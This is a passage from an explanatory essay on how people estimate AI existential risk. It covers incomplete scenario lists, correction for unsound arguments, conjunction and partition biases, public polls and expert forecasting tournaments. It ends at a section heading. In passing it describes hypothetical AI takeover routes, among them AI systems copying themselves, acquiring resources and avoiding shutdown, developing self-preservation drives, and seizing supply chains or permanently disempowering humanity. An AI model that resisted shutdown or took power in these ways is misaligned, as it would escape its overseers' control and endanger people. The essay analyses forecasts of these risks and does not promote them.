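The same arithmetic can also produce alarming estimates. An unlisted route to destruction, such as a slow collapse caused by AI systems too weak for anyone to ban, might get past all four safeguards. If one such route has a 50% chance, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 53%. With four independent routes, each at 50%, it rises to 94%. The 50% is no better founded here than in the optimistic version, because both assign even odds to something unknown, as with the starship.

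A catch-all survival story with only a 5% chance lowers the risk from 6.25% to just 5.9%. A forecaster might defend giving the catch-all a low probability by pointing out that the classifications of the past decade repeatedly list misuse, accidents, competition and misalignment, so wholly new mechanisms seem to be rare. That is some evidence about the pathways to disaster, but weaker evidence about survival, because people have put much less effort into listing the ways things might go well.

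### When the argument itself is wrong

An incomplete list is one of several faults that can spoil a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability *given that the argument is sound*. The underlying theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

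P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

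Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on how courts should handle such fears, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure is almost useless for deciding how worried to be. This doesn't make the collider dangerous, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the chance of disaster may be tiny even if the argument fails.

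Estimates of AI risk are much larger, and the correction changes some of them more than others. The table shows three of the imaginary people from the survival-story calculation, assuming that each argument has a 10% chance of being unsound and that the risk is 20% if it is.

| Person | Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 7.6% |
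| Pessimist | 65.6% | 61.0% |

The strong optimist's risk rises 200-fold, while the pessimist's falls slightly. Very low figures are fragile because they require great confidence in the argument as well as in AI, and the same is true of very high ones. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe would end up at about 92%, which makes survival roughly 80 times as likely as before.

A 10% chance of error is not unreasonable for this kind of work, given the arithmetic slip in the survival-story paper. The 20% risk assumed if the argument fails is harder to justify. If that risk were 0.1% instead, the strong optimist would end up at only about 0.02%. The formula shows that an extreme estimate also needs a figure for the risk if its argument fails, but choosing that figure raises the same difficulty as the catch-all.

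### Exhaustive free association

People are most likely to forget the catch-all when they eliminate possibilities one at a time. Bostock named this mistake "exhaustive free association" in *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (October 2025). Someone making it rules out A, B, C and D, then concludes that nothing is left because "I can't think of any more things it could be".

Bostock gives the example of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, who had taken part in a tournament on existential risks. In Bostock's account, they listed the main ways AI might kill everyone, such as a pandemic, nuclear war or chemical weapons. They judged each unlikely to kill everyone and arrived at a very low probability. They had not considered, for example, an AI system that takes over the world's supply chains and heats the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product of its industry.

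Bostock calls this bad reasoning that is almost good. A mathematician who proves that a problem has exactly 523 cases and then checks them all has a valid proof. Someone who has planned many parties can probably list everything the next one needs. The method fails when someone has neither proof that the list is complete nor experience of similar cases. Psychologists also found in an experiment with fault trees that people badly underestimate what a shortened list leaves out.

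A participant in the tournament replied that the forecasters hadn't reasoned like this. Most stopped before listing weapons. They tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from ordinary technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, and mostly couldn't think of any way for it to become that powerful. The participant thought "proof by failure of imagination" was a better name.

This is one person's recollection, but Bostock wasn't one of the forecasters and was unsure even of their final figure. If the participant is right, the story about the overheated atmosphere wouldn't have changed the forecasters' minds, because it only adds another method of killing. They doubted that an AI system could become powerful enough to use any such method. They could still be wrong about that, and being unable to imagine how AI might gain power is weak evidence that it can't.

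Another commenter suggested listing the things people need in order to live, such as farmland, clean water and breathable air, and considering whether AI could take each of them away. AI systems that outbid people for land, for example, might cause starvation without using a weapon. Such a list is more likely to be complete than one made up of threats like pandemics and wars, which come to mind because they have killed many people before. However, it covers only extinction and leaves out scenarios in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control.

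A third comment defends the use of incomplete lists. A forecaster can add up the risks from the listed pathways, then adjust the total for whatever is missing. If the adjustment is small, an observer may think the forecaster forgot the missing pathways, when in fact the forecaster judged their risk to be small. Vermeer's study of three routes isn't an example of Bostock's mistake, because it didn't rule out extinction.

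Pessimists can make the same mistake about ways to survive. They may expect alignment, a ban and oversight all to fail, and conclude that humanity is doomed because they can't think of another way out. They might miss Dung's example, in which many AI systems hold each other in check. Soares's list of things that must all go right is open to a similar objection, since humanity may be able to survive without several of them. The objection is weaker against the chess argument, which doesn't depend on having examined every human plan.

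In a conflict with a far more capable AI system, both sides could benefit from options missing from the list, but the system would presumably be better at finding unlisted attacks than people would be at finding unlisted defences, unless people had trustworthy AI to help them. Some unlisted ways to survive don't depend on anyone finding them. For example, advanced AI systems might turn out not to pursue long-term goals at all, for some reason nobody has thought of yet.

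## Experiments on how stories and lists change judgement

A forecaster can overlook what is missing from a list, or give too much weight to what is on it. Psychologists have measured both mistakes since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, illness, weather and politics. Very few similar studies have been about AI.

### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of several events happening in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The invasion is an extra condition, so it cannot raise the probability. But the average answer (a geometric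 mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They found it with other events too. The forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. In British Columbia, 245 students gave a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America a 2.2% chance, and such a flood caused by an earthquake in California a 3.1% chance.

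The extra detail seems to work by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. More than half (58%) chose the second. When the second option instead said that another man, Mr G., was over 55, only 29% of a different group of 90 students made the same mistake. Mr G. is just as likely as Mr F. to be over 55, but his age doesn't help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack. Motives have a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all.

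The perfume samples in the earlier virus scenario are this kind of detail, because they explain why anyone would agree to spread a virus.

The Poland result has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland, while the longer version pointed out a way for relations to break down. In that case, forecasters gave the bare event too low a probability, and the story partly corrected that mistake. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows what the right probability was. A person who becomes more worried after reading a detailed AI scenario could likewise be misled by a good story or noticing a danger they had missed.

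That explanation doesn't apply to the heart attack question, where students saw both statements side by side. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticised the form of the question, arguing that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people make the conjunction error less often when they think about numbers of people. A doctor can do this by picturing a hundred patients, but the method is less useful for AI catastrophe because there are no cases to count.

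Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but "highly misleading" as the main way of judging how likely it is. People overrate the chance of an outcome that depends on a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underrate one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Yudkowsky used the Poland experiment in *Burdensome Details* to warn against futurists who write plausible and very detailed histories of the future. But a plan for keeping AI safe also depends on a series of likely steps, in which developers test the model, restrict its access, watch what it does and switch it off if something goes wrong. If people judge that plan as they judge other plans, they will be too confident that it will work.

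### Deaths that make the news

Stories also affect judgement by making an event easy to imagine. In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the yearly number of American deaths from 40 causes, after learning the figure for car accidents. They put diabetes at about 1,500 deaths, when the true figure was about 39,000. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which killed 11 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had the same bias. They ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, which killed almost 100 times as many people.

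Slovic and colleagues note that the newspapers may have influenced readers or been influenced by readers' interests. They also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. That could have happened to some people who read the AI doomsday lists in September 2026.

The same habit can make people too relaxed. Research from 1962 found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining one that had never happened. Someone who relies on films will find an existential catastrophe easy to take seriously, but someone who relies on memory will find it hard because nobody has experienced one.

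### A car that won't start

In the experiment with the shortened fault tree, students estimated how often different problems stop a car from starting. They divided 100 failures among the branches of a diagram, which showed six kinds of cause (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six missing. The instructions warned everyone that the list probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

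A student who saw the short version should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The expected figures below come from the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the short tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | Expected "other" | Actual "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
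| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students raised their figure for "other", but by far too little, and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference is uncertain, but experience may have helped.

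A follow-up study is more directly relevant to long lists. People who saw a short tree judged starting failures *of any kind* to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. So the number of causes shown affected their estimate of the total as well as how they divided it up.

A forecaster who considers three AI pathways and adds a little for "anything else" may well be adding too little, but the experiment doesn't show how much to add. The missing branches were familiar problems, such as a flat battery, which the students could have remembered with more effort. With AI, the missing pathways may be ones nobody has thought of, or there may be hardly any.

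### Splitting one possibility into several

"Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same thing. People usually give the second description a higher probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect, which they called unpacking, in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions, according to how much evidence each description brings to mind:

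judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here H and A are the two alternatives, and s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for each one feels. Unpacking H reminds people of more evidence for it, which raises s(H) and therefore the judged probability of H. Unpacking A lowers that probability.

In an invented example, catastrophe has a support of 2 and survival a support of 8, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If a list of pathways doubles the support for catastrophe, the probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If a list of survival stories doubles the support for survival instead, it falls to 2/18, or 11%. Reading both lists brings it back to 20%. The judgement shifts even though nothing about AI has changed. Most classifications list only disasters, while Cappelen and colleagues list only ways to survive, so someone who reads just one kind would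 tend to end up too worried or not worried enough.

The theory implies that when there are only two alternatives, such as rain and no rain, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some totals above 100% and others below it. The basic unpacking effect still holds, but the formula is too rough to correct anyone's estimate.

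Thinking harder about the future may make people's probability judgements worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the future of Canada and of Japan. As each possible future became easier to imagine, the experts gave it a higher probability, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big one. According to Collins's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes did better in ordinary forecasting and were quicker to change their minds when the evidence went against them. The open-mindedness that usually makes people better forecasters can therefore also lead them to give too many scenarios a high probability.

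### Equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes collecting probabilities from others, also showed it.

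The wording of a question alone can change the categories people consider. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and their estimates move towards 50%. People asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday tend to think of seven days, and their estimates move towards one in seven. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported this in 2003, from studies with between 42 and 144 people each. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter, their typical estimate of the applicant's chances was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

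Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results replicated, including the one about the job applicant, but the effects were usually smaller. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, counts seven effects that were in the original direction but weaker, one that matched the original size and two that were indistinguishable from zero. The study in which people chose between a bet and a safer option replicated worst. In 2003, 23% took the bet with one wording and 11% with the other, but Ding and Feldman found no consistent difference. This is slightly reassuring, because it suggests that wording that changes people's estimates may not change their decisions.

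The bias also persists when people have money at stake. The Journalist's Resource summarises experiments in which people traded on the results of sports events. When the researchers split a range of results into smaller ranges, people's probabilities for the parts added up to more than their probability for the whole, typically by 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for the football World Cup. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias remains when people give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, at least if they have no training.

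Three hypothetical questionnaires about AI illustrate the effect. The first has two boxes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", so dividing the probability equally among the boxes would put the risk at 50%. The second has nine pathways to catastrophe and one box for "no catastrophe", which would put it at 90%. The third has nine kinds of good future and one box for catastrophe, which would put it at 10%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5%, but gives this equal split a fifth of the weight in their answer, would report 14%, 22% and 6% respectively. Cowen's critics accused him of counting possibilities on purpose, but these experiments suggest that people do it slightly without noticing.

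### Eleven arguments and a talk at Harvard

AI Impacts has tested how the American public reacts to arguments about AI. In four polls, about 570 people in total estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate. One of the eleven was a control, which had the same introduction as the others but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

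In the main poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 65% of the 500 participants didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the argument about music the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. One person who rated an argument four out of five for being compelling cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some of the changes were probably noise, since participants using a slider couldn't easily find their earlier number again.

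In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Support theory would predict this difference, because counterarguments add support for survival, but we would also expect it if the counterarguments were good. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the first poll had only 40 people and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people between polls.

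The arguments that did best were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using very destructive tools or changes coming too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a hostile or competing species did less well. The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it mentioned experts who put the risk at 5%. A commenter suggested that people lowered their answers towards this figure, since their average before reading anything was 24%.

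The other study took place at a book event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and answered questions from the audience. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

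*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The change looks large because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

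People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, but they call the result tentative, and two people are too few to support an explanation.

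The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an equally good talk arguing that the danger is small. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, even on an anonymous form. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study.

Kestin and Soares note that people became more confident as well as more worried, and take this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. They may be right, but greater confidence doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time.

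### What might carry over to AI researchers

The professional forecasters in Istanbul, the mechanics and the decision analysts all made versions of these mistakes, so AI researchers probably do too. Knowing a subject well seems to help, at least against the tendency to give every possibility on a list an equal share of the probability. But a mechanic with 15 years' experience has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, whereas an AI researcher may know a lot about how models work without having any experience of an AI catastrophe.

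The way researchers usually give their estimates may add to the problem. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied probabilities that experts enter online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. These probabilities can drift towards equal shares and can also be influenced by the expert's earlier answers. Prava and colleagues developed a model to estimate and correct for these effects.

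None of these experiments compared AI researchers who saw a long list of catastrophes with others who saw a short list or none. The polls by AI Impacts gave each person a single argument, and the Harvard audience heard one case at length. So there is good reason to expect a long list to inflate estimates of AI risk, but no measurement of how much. Researchers could easily run a fair test by randomly assigning experts to three groups. One group would estimate the total risk, another would estimate the risk from each of ten pathways and a catch-all, and the third would estimate the probability of each of several ways to survive. If the groups' answers implied very different totals, the format would explain some of the difference.

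The effect of adding causes to a question is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. Adding an invasion of Poland to the question multiplied the forecasters' estimate by a little over three, and the other added causes had smaller effects. Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates for Carlsmith's argument, 0.00002% and 65%, differ by a factor of more than three million. Even a threefold error in the same direction on each of the argument's six premises would account for a factor of only 729.

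## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Thorstad and Kokotajlo made their estimates separately. If they had debated them, they might have moved closer together or found that they were thinking of different pathways. Since 2022, researchers have looked into both possibilities by bringing together people with high and low estimates and asking for their reasons.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It invited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe (more than 10% of people dying within five years).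 The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Bostock thought the superforecasters had ruled out weapons one by one. One participant denied this, but the comments of another, who appears under the alias Gus, fit Bostock's account better. Gus wrote that "there has to be a credible method of causing extinction" and that most people in the tournament thought nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids were unlikely to cause it. Probably only some of the forecasters reasoned as Bostock described.

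By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models reached on three tests, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

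This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is weak evidence about whether better AI will kill people, since someone could expect rapid progress and still doubt that AI will kill anyone. Most of the evidence that anyone forecasts well comes from political questions that resolve within two years.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

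The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate doesn't seem to have been the main cause of that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the groups.

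Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate for narrowing the gap was a finding by METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

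In one fairly typical pair, a sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would hardly change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. On average, learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap.

### Pathways and dates

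The participants also gave separate probabilities for different outcomes by 2100. The table shows the medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |
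| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The two groups disagreed far more about some pathways than others. Their estimates differ by a factor of 600 for intentional killing by AI but only about 17 for misuse. The sceptics consider misuse the most likely of the three routes to extinction, while the concerned group considers it the least likely. The last row shows that the sceptics also expect powerful AI this century, so doubts about its arrival don't explain the disagreement. They doubt that it would acquire goals that lead it to kill everyone, or that killing everyone would be practical.

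The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected nearly all of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics put the risk at 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. (These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up to 30%.) Both totals also combine very different outcomes, from widespread misery to extinction.

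The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which everyone survives under permanent AI rule wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe of this kind. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, though some participants didn't think this would necessarily be bad.

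### Whether survival is the default

Three sceptics' main objection was that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group thought that survival requires a long series of things to go right. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the first kind of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure". Carlsmith and Soares differed in the same way over how to set up the problem.

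Teshi put the chance of extinction at around 60% without making "a strong claim about a specific causal pathway". Teshi based the estimate on the expectation that people would lose control to much more capable systems, whose aims would then shape the planet. So at least some high estimates don't come from adding up scenarios, and refuting a particular scenario would do little to lower them.

One conversation got close to the underlying disagreement. Blake, a sceptic whose estimate was about one in a thousand, admitted that current safeguards looked insufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley, from the concerned group, couldn't see how such a low estimate fit those views. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and added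 that most random arrangements of the universe's atoms would contain no humans.

The question is reasonable because some of the unknown possibilities are bad. The random atoms are a poor answer to it, though, because the future starts from a world with eight billion people who are trying to stay alive. Blake and Wesley had both filled in the catch-all without much evidence, one mostly with survival and the other mostly with extinction.

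The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. All eight concerned participants who answered said they would be less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't change their estimates.

### How the question changes the answer

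The answers of 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't show how common their views are. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

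| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Any catastrophe that results from people's inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, so the probability given for loss of control shouldn't be higher than the one for AI advances in general. Yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

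Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one version at random. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in the means, so the wording probably raised the answers. The means differ by only about three points, and the medians exaggerate the effect because people favour round numbers.

As with the invasion of Poland, nobody contradicted themselves, and naming the cause may have either misled people or reminded them of a real danger. Some may instead have assumed a loss of control and estimated only whether it would lead to extinction, in which case a higher answer would be consistent.

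Another part of the survey had a larger effect in the opposite direction. It asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. That is well below the other means, although the category is at least as broad and the question assumed very advanced AI. Support theory would predict this, because the list included good outcomes as well as bad ones.

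Members of the public can be far more sensitive to the format of the question. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of unlikely events with their odds.

The AI researchers don't seem to have had Carlsmith's pathway foremost in mind. Of the eleven traits they were asked whether at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. Many worried about other pathways. For example, 73% thought AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question didn't separate how likely a danger was from how bad it would be.

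The AI experts surveyed weren't good at forecasting AI. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, to find the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Those who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

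That division resembles the one between the sceptics and the concerned group, and it would affect every pathway that starts with misalignment. But "worldviews" may be too strong, because Field counted correlations as weak as 0.25. The camps also overlap. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. None of the nine statements was about misuse, so the survey couldn't have revealed a disagreement about engineered diseases.

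The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about them. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

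### Opinion in 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophe. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The 2022 tournament used the same definition of a catastrophe, and its AI experts gave a 12% chance without any condition about progress. So four years of rapid improvement don't seem to have made experts more worried, although the two groups had different members.

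Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These fairly specific pathways don't explain the estimates for catastrophe, because a failed power grid could easily kill 50 people, but a catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million.

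Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as substantial risks of their own. Two forecasters could therefore give the same pandemic the same probability, but only one of them would count it as an AI catastrophe.

Individual researchers gave much higher figures during the public debate that September. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures come from people who chose to speak out, and their conditions differ.

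Surveys have a milder form of the same problem. In February 2026, 59 people who had attended a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that AI ethicists were unlikely to attend such a summit. AI researchers gave 5% on another question, but the audience that came to hear Soares at Harvard initially gave 50% on a version adapted by Kestin and Soares.

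*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. Almost all of the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. This is more agreement than any group of people has shown, but it is weak evidence about the risk. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

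### One number with several meanings

A single probability can also hide how much a person knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. With the same knowledge of the die, one person could put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6 by counting only the known star, and another could put it at 4/6 by counting every side that might have one. CSET suggests reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility.

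Sceptics and worried people may disagree about AI partly because sceptics count the pathways that somebody has demonstrated, while worried people count those that nobody has ruled out. This can't explain all of the disagreement, since Blake and Wesley still disagreed after comparing their reasons at length.

Forecasters in the same group can also disagree about which events would raise the risk. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, considered what it would mean if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Vincent thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't. Stella thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and put the risk at 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. The overall estimates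 implied by their answers, about 30% and 10%, don't show that they disagreed about whether such growth would raise or lower the risk.

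## Detailed scenarios and the demand to say exactly how

Vincent and Stella could interpret the same burst of growth in opposite ways because each had a different story about what would come before and after it. A few writers have published such stories in full, with dates, decisions and an ending. These stories are detailed enough for critics who ask exactly how AI would kill everyone, though those critics can find plenty in them to dispute.

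### Four stories and what their authors claim

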